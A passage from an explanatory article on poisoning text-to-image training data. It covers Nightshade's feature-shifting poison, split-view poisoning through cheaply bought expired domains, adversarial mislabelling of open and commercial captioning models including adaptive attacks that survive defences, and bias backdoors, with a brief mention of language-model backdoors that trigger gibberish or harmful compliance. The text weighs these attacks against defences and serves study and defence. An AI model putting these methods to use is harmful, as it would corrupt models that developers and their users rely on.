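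To represent the second concept, cats, the attacker repeatedly prompts a clean image generator for "a photo of a cat". These pictures, called anchor images, show cats as such a model already draws them. Pairing them with captions about dogs would make potent poison but would be easy to spot, so Nightshade starts with a real photograph of a dog that matches its caption. It then slightly changes the pixels until the model's image encoder represents the photograph much as it represents a picture of a cat.

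The change to the pixels, $\delta$, is the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\left\|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\right\|_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\left(\|\delta\|_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\right).$$

$x$ is the natural photograph of a dog, and $x_a$ is an anchor image of a cat. $F$ is the feature extractor, the part of an image generator that turns a picture into numbers. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered photograph and those of the cat image, so making it small moves the dog's features towards the cat's.

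The second term limits how visible the change is. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people, and $p$ is the largest difference allowed without penalty. The $\max$ keeps the term at zero until the change exceeds $p$, after which the term grows with the excess, weighted by $\alpha$. The optimisation therefore searches for a change that brings the picture as close to the cat as possible while remaining hard for a viewer to notice.

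This works because a latent diffusion model trains on the encoder's compressed code, not the pixels. A person who looks at the pair sees a dog and a matching caption, so the poison is clean-label, but the generator receives something close to the code of a cat.

Much of Nightshade's potency seems to come from its careful choice of captions and anchors, since shifting an image's features does not explain it alone. Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group, also shifts features by making subtle changes to artworks, to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a model on 10 to 20 of their images. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze to poison a word, they needed 800 samples, about as many as with plain mislabelling.

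Making one poison image took 94 seconds on average on a single Titan RTX graphics card, so a hundred would take a little over two and a half hours.

### What fifty to two hundred samples did

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the same four models. For each concept, they generated 1,000 images from a short prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and used a CLIP classifier to identify which of the 91 objects or 30 styles each image showed. They also had 185 people each rate how well 20 images matched their prompts. They counted the attack as successful on an image if the rater called the match "not very accurate" or "not accurate at all".

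The attack success rate was about 70 to 80 percent with 50 poison samples and above 84 percent with 200. The rate for clean models was just under 8 percent, so the poison must have caused most of these failures. In the published examples from SDXL, the pictures clearly showed the second concept once the model had trained on 100 or more poison samples.

The success rate counts any failure to draw the requested concept, so 75 percent does not mean that 75 percent of the images showed cats. It is the right measure for someone who wants to make a word useless, but it does not measure how often a particular image appeared, which is what an advertiser or propagandist who needs that image would want to know.

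The measure also misses some damage. Some images that the classifier accepted as dogs were incoherent, including one of a dog with six legs. Raters found only 40 percent of the accepted images usable after 25 poison samples and 20 percent after 50.

Cross-attention maps gave some evidence of what had changed in Stable Diffusion 2. A clean model linked the word "hat" to a hat-shaped region of the picture. After training on 200 samples that tied hats to bananas, the model linked the word to a banana-shaped region instead. The poison had changed what the model drew for the word, rather than simply adding noise to the picture.

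In these first tests, the attacker made the poison with a clean copy of the model under attack. A real attacker may not have one, particularly if the target is a commercial service. Shan and colleagues also made poison with one model and used it on another, and the attack still worked well. They tested this transfer only among four models, all from 2023 or earlier.

### Effects on other words

Shan and colleagues found that the poison also affects concepts close in meaning, so asking a poisoned model for a puppy instead of a dog would often fail to avoid the problem. In SDXL, they measured the attack success rate for other concepts, grouped by their distance from the poisoned one in the embedding space of CLIP's text encoder.

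| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group, on average | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The rates in the last row are no higher than those of a clean model, so the poison did not affect the great majority of concepts. The poison also spread from one kind of concept to another. Poison aimed at "fantasy art" affected prompts for dragons and for Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist.

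A likely reason the poison spreads to related words is that the text encoder gives them similar vectors. Training that changes what the generator draws for the vector of "dog" also changes what it draws for nearby vectors. BadT2I's object backdoor spread from "dog" to "puppy" in a similar way.

Attacks on different words can also add up. After 250 Nightshade attacks, SDXL could no longer generate meaningful images, even for words that nobody had attacked. *Awakening the Hydra*, a later paper on this collapse, attributes what researchers now call "implosion" to training pairs that link text and pictures in conflicting ways. But a collapse requires much more poison than an attack on one word. At 100 samples per word, 250 attacks would take 25,000 samples, a quarter of the number of clean pairs in a 100,000-pair update.

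### How the requirement grows

Shan and colleagues measured how much poison a larger training set requires by adding clean pictures of the target concept, and of related ones, to the model they trained from scratch. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent success rate grew in a straight line, at about 2 percent of the related clean images:

$$n_{\text{poison}}\approx 0.02\;n_{\text{clean}}.$$

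The rule fits the earlier result for this model, where concepts had 2,260 related clean images on average and about 50 poison samples were enough to do serious damage. The rule also implies that a hundred images would not always be enough.

| Related clean images | Poison samples at 2 percent | Where the first figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2,260 | About 45 | Average concept in the model trained from scratch |
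| 100,000 | 2,000 | Largest number in the scaling test |
| 240,000 | 4,800 | 0.04 percent of LAION-Aesthetic |
| 1.2 million | 24,000 | 0.2 percent of LAION-Aesthetic |

The last two rows extend the rule beyond the range that Shan and colleagues tested, so they are rough estimates. By these estimates, corrupting a typical concept in a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic would take thousands of poison images, or tens of thousands if the concept has many related pictures. That is still a tiny share of the dataset's 600 million images, but one person would struggle to produce and place so many.

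When Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd were updated with new data, 100 to 200 Nightshade samples were enough to corrupt a concept. The models had already learned each concept from 986,000 related images on average, and 2 percent of that would be almost 20,000. The small size of the update probably explains most of why so few were enough. If its 100,000 pairs resembled LAION-Aesthetic, a word with a share of 0.04 percent would appear in about 40 of them, and "dog" in about 100. A hundred poison samples would then equal or outnumber the clean examples of the word in the new data.

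The figure of about a hundred poisoned images therefore applies to small training runs, either an update of this size or a model trained on a million pairs. A developer who updates a model with 100 million new pairs would include about 40,000 clean examples of the same word. Shan and colleagues did not test an update that large, and there is little reason to expect a hundred poisoned images to have the same effect.

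Language models seem to behave differently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger string. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest models'.

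Model size does not seem to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack worked. In fine-tuning, they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

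The more likely explanation is that clean data counteracts an attack on a common word much more than it counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean captions often use the word "dog", and every correct picture of a dog weakens the poison. A trigger string hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so extra clean documents do little to weaken the backdoor. Neither paper tests this explanation directly. If it is correct, a backdoor with a rare trigger in an image generator might also need a roughly constant number of poisoned samples, while an attack on a common word would need more as training sets grow.

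### Later training and filters

Shan and colleagues tested whether the attack lasts if the attacker stops publishing poison and the developer keeps training on clean data. They poisoned an SDXL model with 500 samples, then trained it further on clean image-text pairs. This weakened the attack, but after 200,000 clean pairs the model still failed on most prompts for the poisoned word. Souly and colleagues likewise found that clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

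Removing the poison before training would be better, and Shan and colleagues tried several ways to do so, using 300 poison samples for each concept. One filter discarded pairs on which a clean model had an unusually high training loss. It caught 47 percent of the poison when set to discard 10 percent of the clean data as well. That left about 159 poison samples, enough for the attack to succeed almost as often as before. A developer filtering LAION-Aesthetic this way would also lose 60 million good pairs, 10 percent of the dataset, including many unusual pictures that help a model with rare requests.

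A filter that scored how well each picture matched its caption caught 89 percent of plainly mislabelled pairs but less than half of Nightshade's. Shan and colleagues also replaced all the captions with ones from a captioning model. This barely helped, because the model usually recognised the dog in the altered picture and wrote the dog caption that the attack requires.

Another option is to watch for a sudden rise in the number of pictures for one word. But news and fashion also cause such rises, and a hundred extra pictures of dogs would hardly be noticeable in a large collection.

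All of these are general filters that do not look for the changes Nightshade makes to an image, so their failure does not show whether a detector built to find those changes would do better.

### The case for poison as protection

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a tool for artists, film studios, publishers and game producers whose work AI developers use without permission. Website owners can already ask crawlers to stay away, and artists can join opt-out lists. But Shan and colleagues, as quoted by MediaNama (2024), argue that companies can ignore such requests without consequences and that nobody can reliably identify the ones that do.

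Nightshade's developers say they want to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to train on, so that paying for a licence becomes a reasonable alternative. They say they do not want to break models. Ben Zhao, who co-wrote the paper, described the purpose on a University of Chicago podcast as giving "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

The argument depends on deterrence, which does not require every poisoned picture to work. A developer who suspects that some pictures on the web are poisoned has to check all of them or accept some risk. The 2 percent rule suggests that the deterrent is strongest for artists' names. A name may appear with only a few hundred pictures, most of them the artist's own, so poisoned copies could easily exceed 2 percent. One artist could do very little to a common word like "portrait". Pictures that developers collected before the artist used the tool would remain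 clean.

Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some people liken this form of protection to illegal hacking. The comparison is loose, since artists who use Nightshade alter only their own pictures, which affect a model only if a developer chooses to train on them. A more serious problem is that the damage also affects the model's users, most of whom had no part in collecting the data.

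People with other aims can use the same method. In an interview with The Markup (2023), Shawn Shan discussed possible misuse, such as a model that draws a Tesla when someone asks for a luxury car. One of the paper's mislabelling experiments linked sports cars to Teslas.

### Detecting and removing the poison

According to MediaNama, Nightshade's developers warned that AI companies would find ways around its protection, and that the changes it makes to images are more visible on artworks with flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

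Glaze had already gone through several rounds of attack and repair. *GLEAN* (2024), which proposes a method for removing such changes from pictures, notes that the Glaze team responded to two earlier removal methods with an update the team described as more resistant. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested another update, Glaze 2.0, on work by a cartoon artist. The new version changed the pictures more visibly but protected them no better against someone who added noise and then enlarged the image with a second model. These tests concern copying one artist's style through fine-tuning, so they do not show that the same treatment would defeat Nightshade.

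In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) tested Nightshade directly. Anyone can download the protection tools, so they ran the tools on their own pictures to produce as many poisoned examples as they needed, and trained a model to recognise the patterns the tools leave behind.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which used LightShed in its own experiments, describes how it handles a new picture. The model converts the picture into a representation that suppresses its subject and amplifies the added pattern. It then produces a score for how likely the picture is to contain poison, together with an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the pattern itself. Subtracting the estimate gives a cleaned picture:

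$$x_{\text{clean}}=x_{\text{poisoned}}-\hat\delta .$$

If the estimate is close to the change Nightshade made, the result is close to the original artwork, and its features are again those of a dog.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. At that rate it would miss two poisoned pictures in every 10,000, so an attacker would need about 500,000 in the collection to get 100 past it, assuming that LightShed performed as well there as in the test. False alarms matter as much in practice. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which a perfect score on a test set cannot rule out, would flag 600,000 clean pictures in a collection of 600 million.

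A developer who detected a poisoned picture and threw it away would no longer be training on that artist's work, which is part of what artists want. Removing the poison is the greater threat, because it turns the protected picture back into usable training data. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster said that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) goes further, saying the tools offer "only a false sense of protection".

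That verdict is fair for a developer who is determined to use the pictures and willing to clean them first. It is too strong for one who downloads images without checking them, since LightShed protects a model only if somebody runs it. According to the LightShed project page, the researchers share their code only on request and for research, although a large company could build a similar detector from the published method. Artists are also at a disadvantage over time. They can apply a better tool to new work, but they cannot change copies that a developer has already downloaded, and the developer can run each new removal method on those copies.

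Foerster and colleagues found that a single LightShed model could recognise poison from several protection tools, so a developer using it would probably catch someone who corrupted a word with the public version of Nightshade. If an attacker wrote a private tool, LightShed would have no examples of its poison to train on, and detection would depend on how closely the new pattern resembled the known ones.

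## Expired domains and misled captioners: how poison gets into training sets

Shan and colleagues put the Nightshade images into the training data themselves. An outsider would instead have to place an image at a web address that a developer's program visits, and the image would then need a caption that does the intended damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker can gain control of such addresses. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, studied how an attacker can get images mislabeled.

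### Lists of links

LAION-400M and similar collections are lists of web addresses and captions, without the pictures. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures. CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, works the same way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to use it therefore has to scrape the web.

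The list of image addresses stays the same after its release, but whoever controls an address can change the picture behind it. A developer who downloads the pictures later may therefore get different ones from those the maintainer saw when building the list. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning."

An address can be easy to take over because the holder of its domain name has to keep paying to renew it. If the holder stops, anyone can register the domain and put a different picture at the old address. LAION took the pairs in LAION-400M from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021, so some of the addresses were already about seven years old when it published the list.

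The domain's new owner can replace the picture but not the caption, which is part of the list. Replacing a picture of a dog with one of a cat would create dirty-label poison, while replacing it with a Nightshade image would create clean-label poison. LAION's CLIP filter gives little protection because LAION ran it on the original pictures when it built the list. Replacements are filtered only if the developer runs a filter again after downloading.

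### The price of a share

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten published datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups returned no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains that resellers already held, since buying those is often slow and expensive.

| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for 1,000 dollars | Buyable images |
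|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | About 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | About 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | About 232,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | About 2,600 |

The last column is calculated by multiplication. The shares come from the paper's table, though its text gives a slightly higher range for the ten datasets. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Each further dollar buys fewer images, because the calculation starts with the domains that cost least per image.

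Older datasets generally had more pictures on expired domains, but new datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, an attacker could already have gained control of 0.1 percent of its pictures by buying expired domains for less than 1,000 dollars. Some domains had expired during the nearly a year that its maintainers spent collecting the data.

Buying an expired domain affects only the people who download its pictures afterwards. To find out how many people do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests. Carlini says in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models* that the domains gave him control of 0.01 percent of each dataset. The researchers poisoned nothing and answered every request for a picture with an error message.

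The researchers counted a download when a single IP address requested at least 90 percent of a dataset's pictures on their domains, and when those pictures made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this measure, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month. Over six months, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across all the datasets. People rarely downloaded the billion-image collections in full, and more often chose smaller subsets such as LAION-Aesthetic.

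Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They looked for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M, where they had the original files, only one domain clearly matched, and it belonged to a reseller that had replaced every picture with an advertisement.

The search in LAION-400M was less conclusive. By August 2022, about 183 million of its pictures, spread across 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains, had changed at least slightly. The researchers examined only a few thousand of those domains, so they could easily have missed a small attack among so many harmless changes.

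### Are there enough pictures for one word?

In LAION-400M, 1,000 dollars would buy 204,000 images, about two thousand times the hundred or so that Nightshade needs to corrupt one word in a small update. The attack is harder than this ratio makes it look, because the captions are fixed and few of them contain the word the attacker wants. If the purchased images had the same mix of subjects as LAION-Aesthetic, about 200 of their captions would mention a dog, and about 80 would contain a word that appears in 0.04 percent of captions.

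The attacker would also have far less poison than Shan and colleagues' rule requires, which is about 2 percent of the number of related clean images. Someone who buys 0.05 percent of the collection gets, on average, 0.05 percent of the pictures for each word, a fortieth of that requirement. Even buying all the expired domains, which hold 0.71 percent of the pictures, would not be enough.

The attacker has the same problem with small updates. If a developer drew 100,000 pairs at random from the list, about 50 would come from the purchased domains, and probably none of those would mention a dog.

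Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can be more effective by choosing domains for their captions. An abandoned website about a small manufacturer might hold most of the pictures in the dataset's list whose captions mention the company, while an abandoned website about dogs is unlikely to hold 2 percent of all dog pictures. Expired domains are therefore a more plausible way to attack rare words and names than common ones.

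Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning can work when the attacker does not control the captions, though they used a CLIP model rather than an image generator. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000, and then trained the model. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image succeeded 60 percent of the time. In a second test, attempts to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

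The 1,000 pictures made up 0.00025 percent of the collection. So few were probably enough because the collection contained hardly any clean data about the one picture under attack. The result does not show that 1,000 pictures would change what a generator draws for a common word.

### Checking that pictures have not changed

A maintainer can prevent this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a completely different string. If $x_i$ is the original file and $x_i'$ is the one a developer downloads later, the developer keeps the picture only if

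$$H(x_i')=H(x_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The buyer of an expired domain cannot in practice make a different picture with the same hash, so the developer would discard every replacement.

The developer would also lose many good pictures, because websites often resize, crop or compress images. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss with a copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who checked the hashes would have thrown away 62 percent of the available pictures, most of them presumably harmless.

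Perceptual hashes change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so checking downloads against them would keep more of the data. COYO-700M came with such hashes. But Carlini and colleagues argue that an attacker could get past this check by altering a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matched the original's.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers published cryptographic hashes for six datasets, including LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to *img2dataset*, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is off by default, so the hashes protect only developers who choose to use them. On the program's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, its developers suggest the check for users who want to be "extra safe", but warn that it also rejects some good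 pictures.

Among newer datasets, CommonPool includes a hash for each picture, but there were none in three other large web datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper: MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC.

LAION later found another use for the hashes it had computed in early 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' work. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the dataset. It then compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations to find matching links without opening any pictures. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links and released Re-LAION-5B, a revised collection with 5.5 billion pairs.

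A hash can only show that a picture has not changed since the maintainer computed the hash. Carlini and colleagues note that nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes must come from a later download. If someone had replaced a picture before that download, the hash would match the replacement.

Hashes also don't protect against an artist or attacker who publishes a poisoned picture before the maintainer builds the list. For web crawls in general, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. That would make poisoning harder but would also exclude most pictures that appear on only one site.

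Datasets that store copies of web pages aren't affected by later changes to those pages, but they can permanently preserve a malicious edit that was present when a page was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got such edits into 6.5 percent of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, even though editors usually remove vandalism quickly. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back until trusted editors have had time to correct it. This is mainly a concern for language models, although some lists of image links include pictures from Wikipedia.

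### Captioning models as a defence

Many developers replace the captions they find on the web with new ones written by a captioning model, which is a vision-language model. They do this because alt-text is often vague or wrong, but the practice also removes ordinary dirty-label poison. If an attacker publishes a picture of a statue with the caption "a cat", the captioning model will normally describe a statue, and the false caption never reaches the training run.

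Wu and colleagues surveyed the public documentation of 13 text-to-image models released between October 2022 and October 2024. For three of them (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX), they found no concrete information about the training data or captions. Nine of the other ten were trained at least partly on pictures from the internet. All eight documented models from DALL-E 3 onwards used a captioning model.

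OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models. The developers of the other six used models with public weights, which an attacker can download and study. The survey does not cover models released since October 2024, and the three undocumented models could have used either kind of caption.

When a developer rewrites the captions, the effect depends on the kind of poison. In the following examples, the attacker wants the generator to draw statues when users ask for cats.

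| Poison | What a person sees in the picture | New caption | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dirty-label | A statue | Statue | None |
| Nightshade | A cat | Cat | The generator learns statue features for "cat" |
| Adversarial mislabelling | A statue | Cat | The generator learns statue features for "cat" |

Nightshade still works after recaptioning because the new caption is the one the attack requires. But the attacker has to alter the picture to suit the generator's image encoder, so Wu and colleagues expect images made for one generator to have little effect on others. Shan and colleagues' transfer tests, though, were more favourable to the attacker.

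Wu and colleagues propose adversarial mislabelling, an attack that alters the picture to mislead the captioning model instead. The picture and its wrong caption are then ordinary dirty-label poison, whose effect does not depend on a particular generator. Several developers may also use the same captioning model, so one altered picture could affect all of their generators.

### Making the captioning model write "cat"

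The attacker starts with a picture $x_r$ of what the poisoned generator should draw, in this case a statue, and a picture $x_t$ of a cat. The attack searches for a small change $\delta$ to the statue picture that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\,\phi(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\varepsilon.$$

Here $\phi$ is the part of the captioning model that turns a picture into numbers, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures the distance between two sets of those numbers. No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, which keeps the alteration hard to see. If the search succeeds, a person still sees a statue, but the language part of the captioning model receives almost the same numbers as it would for the cat picture, so it describes a cat.

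Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three open captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They counted an altered picture as a success if the caption named the intended subject, did not name the real one, and had a higher CLIP similarity to the cat picture than to the statue picture.

The success rate was 71 to 73 percent for pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 89 to 93 percent for pictures from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed, high-resolution photographs. Wu and colleagues suggest that a detailed photograph has more places to hide an alteration than a picture of a single object on a plain background. The wording of the instruction to CogVLM made little difference when they tried five versions, from a request for a very short caption to one for the most detailed caption possible.

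### What the wrong captions did to image generators

To poison 25 concepts at once, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX on 12,500 image-caption pairs each, including 125 mislabelled pictures for every concept. They measured the attack success rate with a CLIP classifier, as Shan and colleagues had done. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores about 9 percent by this measure.

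| Model | Adversarially mislabelled pictures | Unaltered pictures with false captions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

For the second column, Wu and colleagues left the same pictures unaltered and wrote false captions for them. They conclude that adversarial mislabelling is more potent than ordinary dirty-label poison, and suggest that altered pictures each change the generator's weights more. The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 support this, but for the two larger models the methods differ by only one percentage point, in opposite directions. Each rate is based on ten images for each of the 25 concepts.

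Fewer mislabelled pictures also worked. The success rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 58 percent with 25 pictures per concept, 82 percent with 50, and 89 percent with 100.

The poison behind these results was concentrated, as it was in Shan and colleagues' small updates. At 125 pictures per concept, it made up 3,125 of the 12,500 pairs in the fine-tuning set, or a quarter. Wu and colleagues also trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts, and the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time. Poison made up only about 2.5 percent of that set, but this is still a far larger share than an outsider could expect to place in a collection the size of LAION-400M.

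The fine-tuning tests also left out pictures that had failed to mislead the captioning model. At a failure rate of 28 percent, an attacker would need to get about 174 altered pictures into the data to end up with 125 mislabelled ones. The other 49 would mostly enter training with correct captions.

### Commercial captioning services

An attacker cannot calculate $\phi$ for a company's private captioning model. When Wu and colleagues made pictures to mislead one captioning model, the pictures fooled other models less than 1 percent of the time. They then designed pictures to mislead several public image encoders at once, hoping that an unfamiliar model would make the same mistake. These pictures misled LLaVA 73 percent of the time and BLIP-3 81 percent, even though they were made without either model's internal signals. They misled CogVLM only 19 percent of the time, probably because its image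 encoder differs more from the public ones.

The same version fooled Google's Vertex AI service with 45 percent of the pictures and Microsoft's Azure service with 42 percent. Wu and colleagues then selected pictures that had fooled a service and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with the service's captions. The attack on the resulting image generator succeeded 73 percent of the time with Google's captions and 82 percent with Microsoft's. The paper's abstract reports success of over 73 percent against the services, but that figure describes the generators.

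The selection is somewhat realistic, since anyone can pay for these services and see which pictures get the wrong caption. Both cost less than two dollars per 1,000 captions. Companies can watch for customers who send thousands of nearly identical pictures, but Wu and colleagues needed only a few requests per picture, so this monitoring would probably miss them. They tested the services on only four pairs of concepts.

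Wu and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies. Microsoft replied that it did not think the weakness had a security impact. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also developed Nightshade, see the attack as a possible deterrent to unlicensed training, as Nightshade's developers see theirs. They plan to release a version for artists.

### Defences and attackers who prepare for them

A developer can disturb the attacker's alteration by giving the captioning model a compressed, blurred or noisy copy of each picture. The generator then trains on the original picture with the resulting caption. Wu and colleagues tested this defence on CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the four pairs of concepts for which their attack had worked best. They tested it against both the basic attack and an adaptive one, in which the attacker knows the developer's defences and designs the alteration to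 survive them.

| Treatment before captioning | Wrong captions, basic attack | Wrong captions, adaptive attack | Attack success rate, basic | Attack success rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

The last two columns refer to the image generator. Compression and blur stopped the basic attack completely, since 4 and 9 percent are no worse than a clean model's results. Neither was reliable against an adaptive attacker.

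Filtering the finished image-caption pairs gave similar results. Wu and colleagues set each filter to discard 5 percent of the clean data. A filter for low-quality images removed 6 percent of the poison, one for low-quality captions removed 1 percent, and one based on training loss removed 45 percent. A CLIP filter removed all the poison in the basic attack, because the caption "a cat" does not match a picture of a statue, but only 6 percent in the adaptive attack.

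The basic attack would therefore fail against a developer who runs a sufficiently strict CLIP filter after captioning. The fine-tuning tests, which had success rates of 94 to 99 percent, did not use such a filter.

The attacker in the adaptive tests had the large advantage of knowing the defences and their settings in full. A company could keep these secret, but that would probably not be enough. The version of the attack designed for commercial services did not account for the defences, but still produced wrong captions for 70 to 83 percent of pictures after compression, blur or noise. The CLIP filter removed only 13 percent of its poison.

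DiffPure, an existing method for cleaning altered pictures, was much more effective. It adds enough noise to a picture to hide the alteration, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Even in the adaptive attack, only 1.7 percent of the pictures received the wrong caption.

The reconstruction also loses detail from the original pictures, which makes the captions worse. The average CLIP similarity between the original pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the pairs scored below 0.2, a common cutoff, so a developer would normally discard them. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clean pictures with such captions, its output was noticeably worse. For example, a prompt for two small birds on rocks by the sea produced an image with no birds.

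Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on a single Titan RTX graphics card, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, one card would need about 580 years to clean the 408 million pictures in LAION-400M. A large company could use thousands of faster cards, but it would still pay to clean hundreds of millions of harmless pictures to catch a few bad ones.

The damage to the captions may be easier to reduce, though Wu and colleagues did not test either of the following ideas. They used a ready-made version of DiffPure trained on ImageNet, with its standard settings, and a purifier trained on more varied pictures might preserve more detail. A developer could also use the cleaned copy only as a check, and discard a picture if its captions before and after cleaning named different subjects. Most pairs would then keep their original, better captions, but cleaning would still take as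 much computation.

Using several captioning models is a cheaper defence, but its success depends on how the developer chooses among their captions. Nvidia's SANA has several models describe each picture, then picks a caption at random, giving better odds to those that CLIP scores as a closer match. Wu and colleagues imitated this with three captioning models. When the choice was as random as the method allows, the adaptive attack produced a wrong caption 38 percent of the time, and the attack on the generator succeeded 60 percent of the time. When the program always chose the caption with the highest CLIP similarity, those figures rose to 99 percent and 84 percent. The attacker had designed the pictures to match the false caption in CLIP, so selecting by CLIP similarity favoured that caption.

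Captioning models could also let an attacker use more of the pictures on expired domains. With captions from the web, the buyer of a domain can use only the pictures whose existing captions contain the right word. If the developer rewrites the captions, adversarial mislabelling could in principle make the captioning model use that word for any of the purchased pictures. The attacker could then use all 204,000 purchased images in LAION-400M, far more than the roughly 8,000 that the 2 percent rule implies for a word with 408,000 clean images. Nobody has tested this combination, and the rule comes from much smaller training runs. A developer who checked cryptographic hashes before captioning would discard the altered pictures.

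## Backdooring Bias: social and political slants set off by ordinary words

Naseh and colleagues poison a model with ordinary-looking pictures and true captions, without altering pixels as Nightshade and adversarial mislabelling do. The backdoor changes only details that the user's prompt leaves open, such as a doctor's skin colour or the colour of a wall. The work first appeared as *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (2024), then at the USENIX Security conference as *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025).

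### Details the prompt leaves open

No prompt fixes everything in a picture. Someone who asks for a president writing a letter has not said whether the president is bald or what colour his tie is, so the model has to fill in these details. If $b$ stands for one version of such a detail, the probability that the model draws picture $x$ for prompt $y$ is

$$P(x\mid y)=\sum_b P(b\mid y)\,P(x\mid b,y).$$

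$P(b\mid y)$ is how often the model produces each version, and $P(x\mid b,y)$ describes the pictures it generates for a given version. With BadT2I's object backdoor, a user who asks for a dog gets a cat and can see at once that something is wrong. The bias backdoor mainly changes $P(b\mid y)$. Each picture still matches the prompt and could plausibly have come from a clean model. Only the proportions are unusual, and a user can learn very little about them from one or two pictures.

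*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) had already used backdoors to bias image generators, with everyday words as triggers. It argued that a backdoor that turns every triggered prompt into the same output would be easy to detect. Some of its models were biased even without a trigger, but the paper presented these as deliberately blatant examples.

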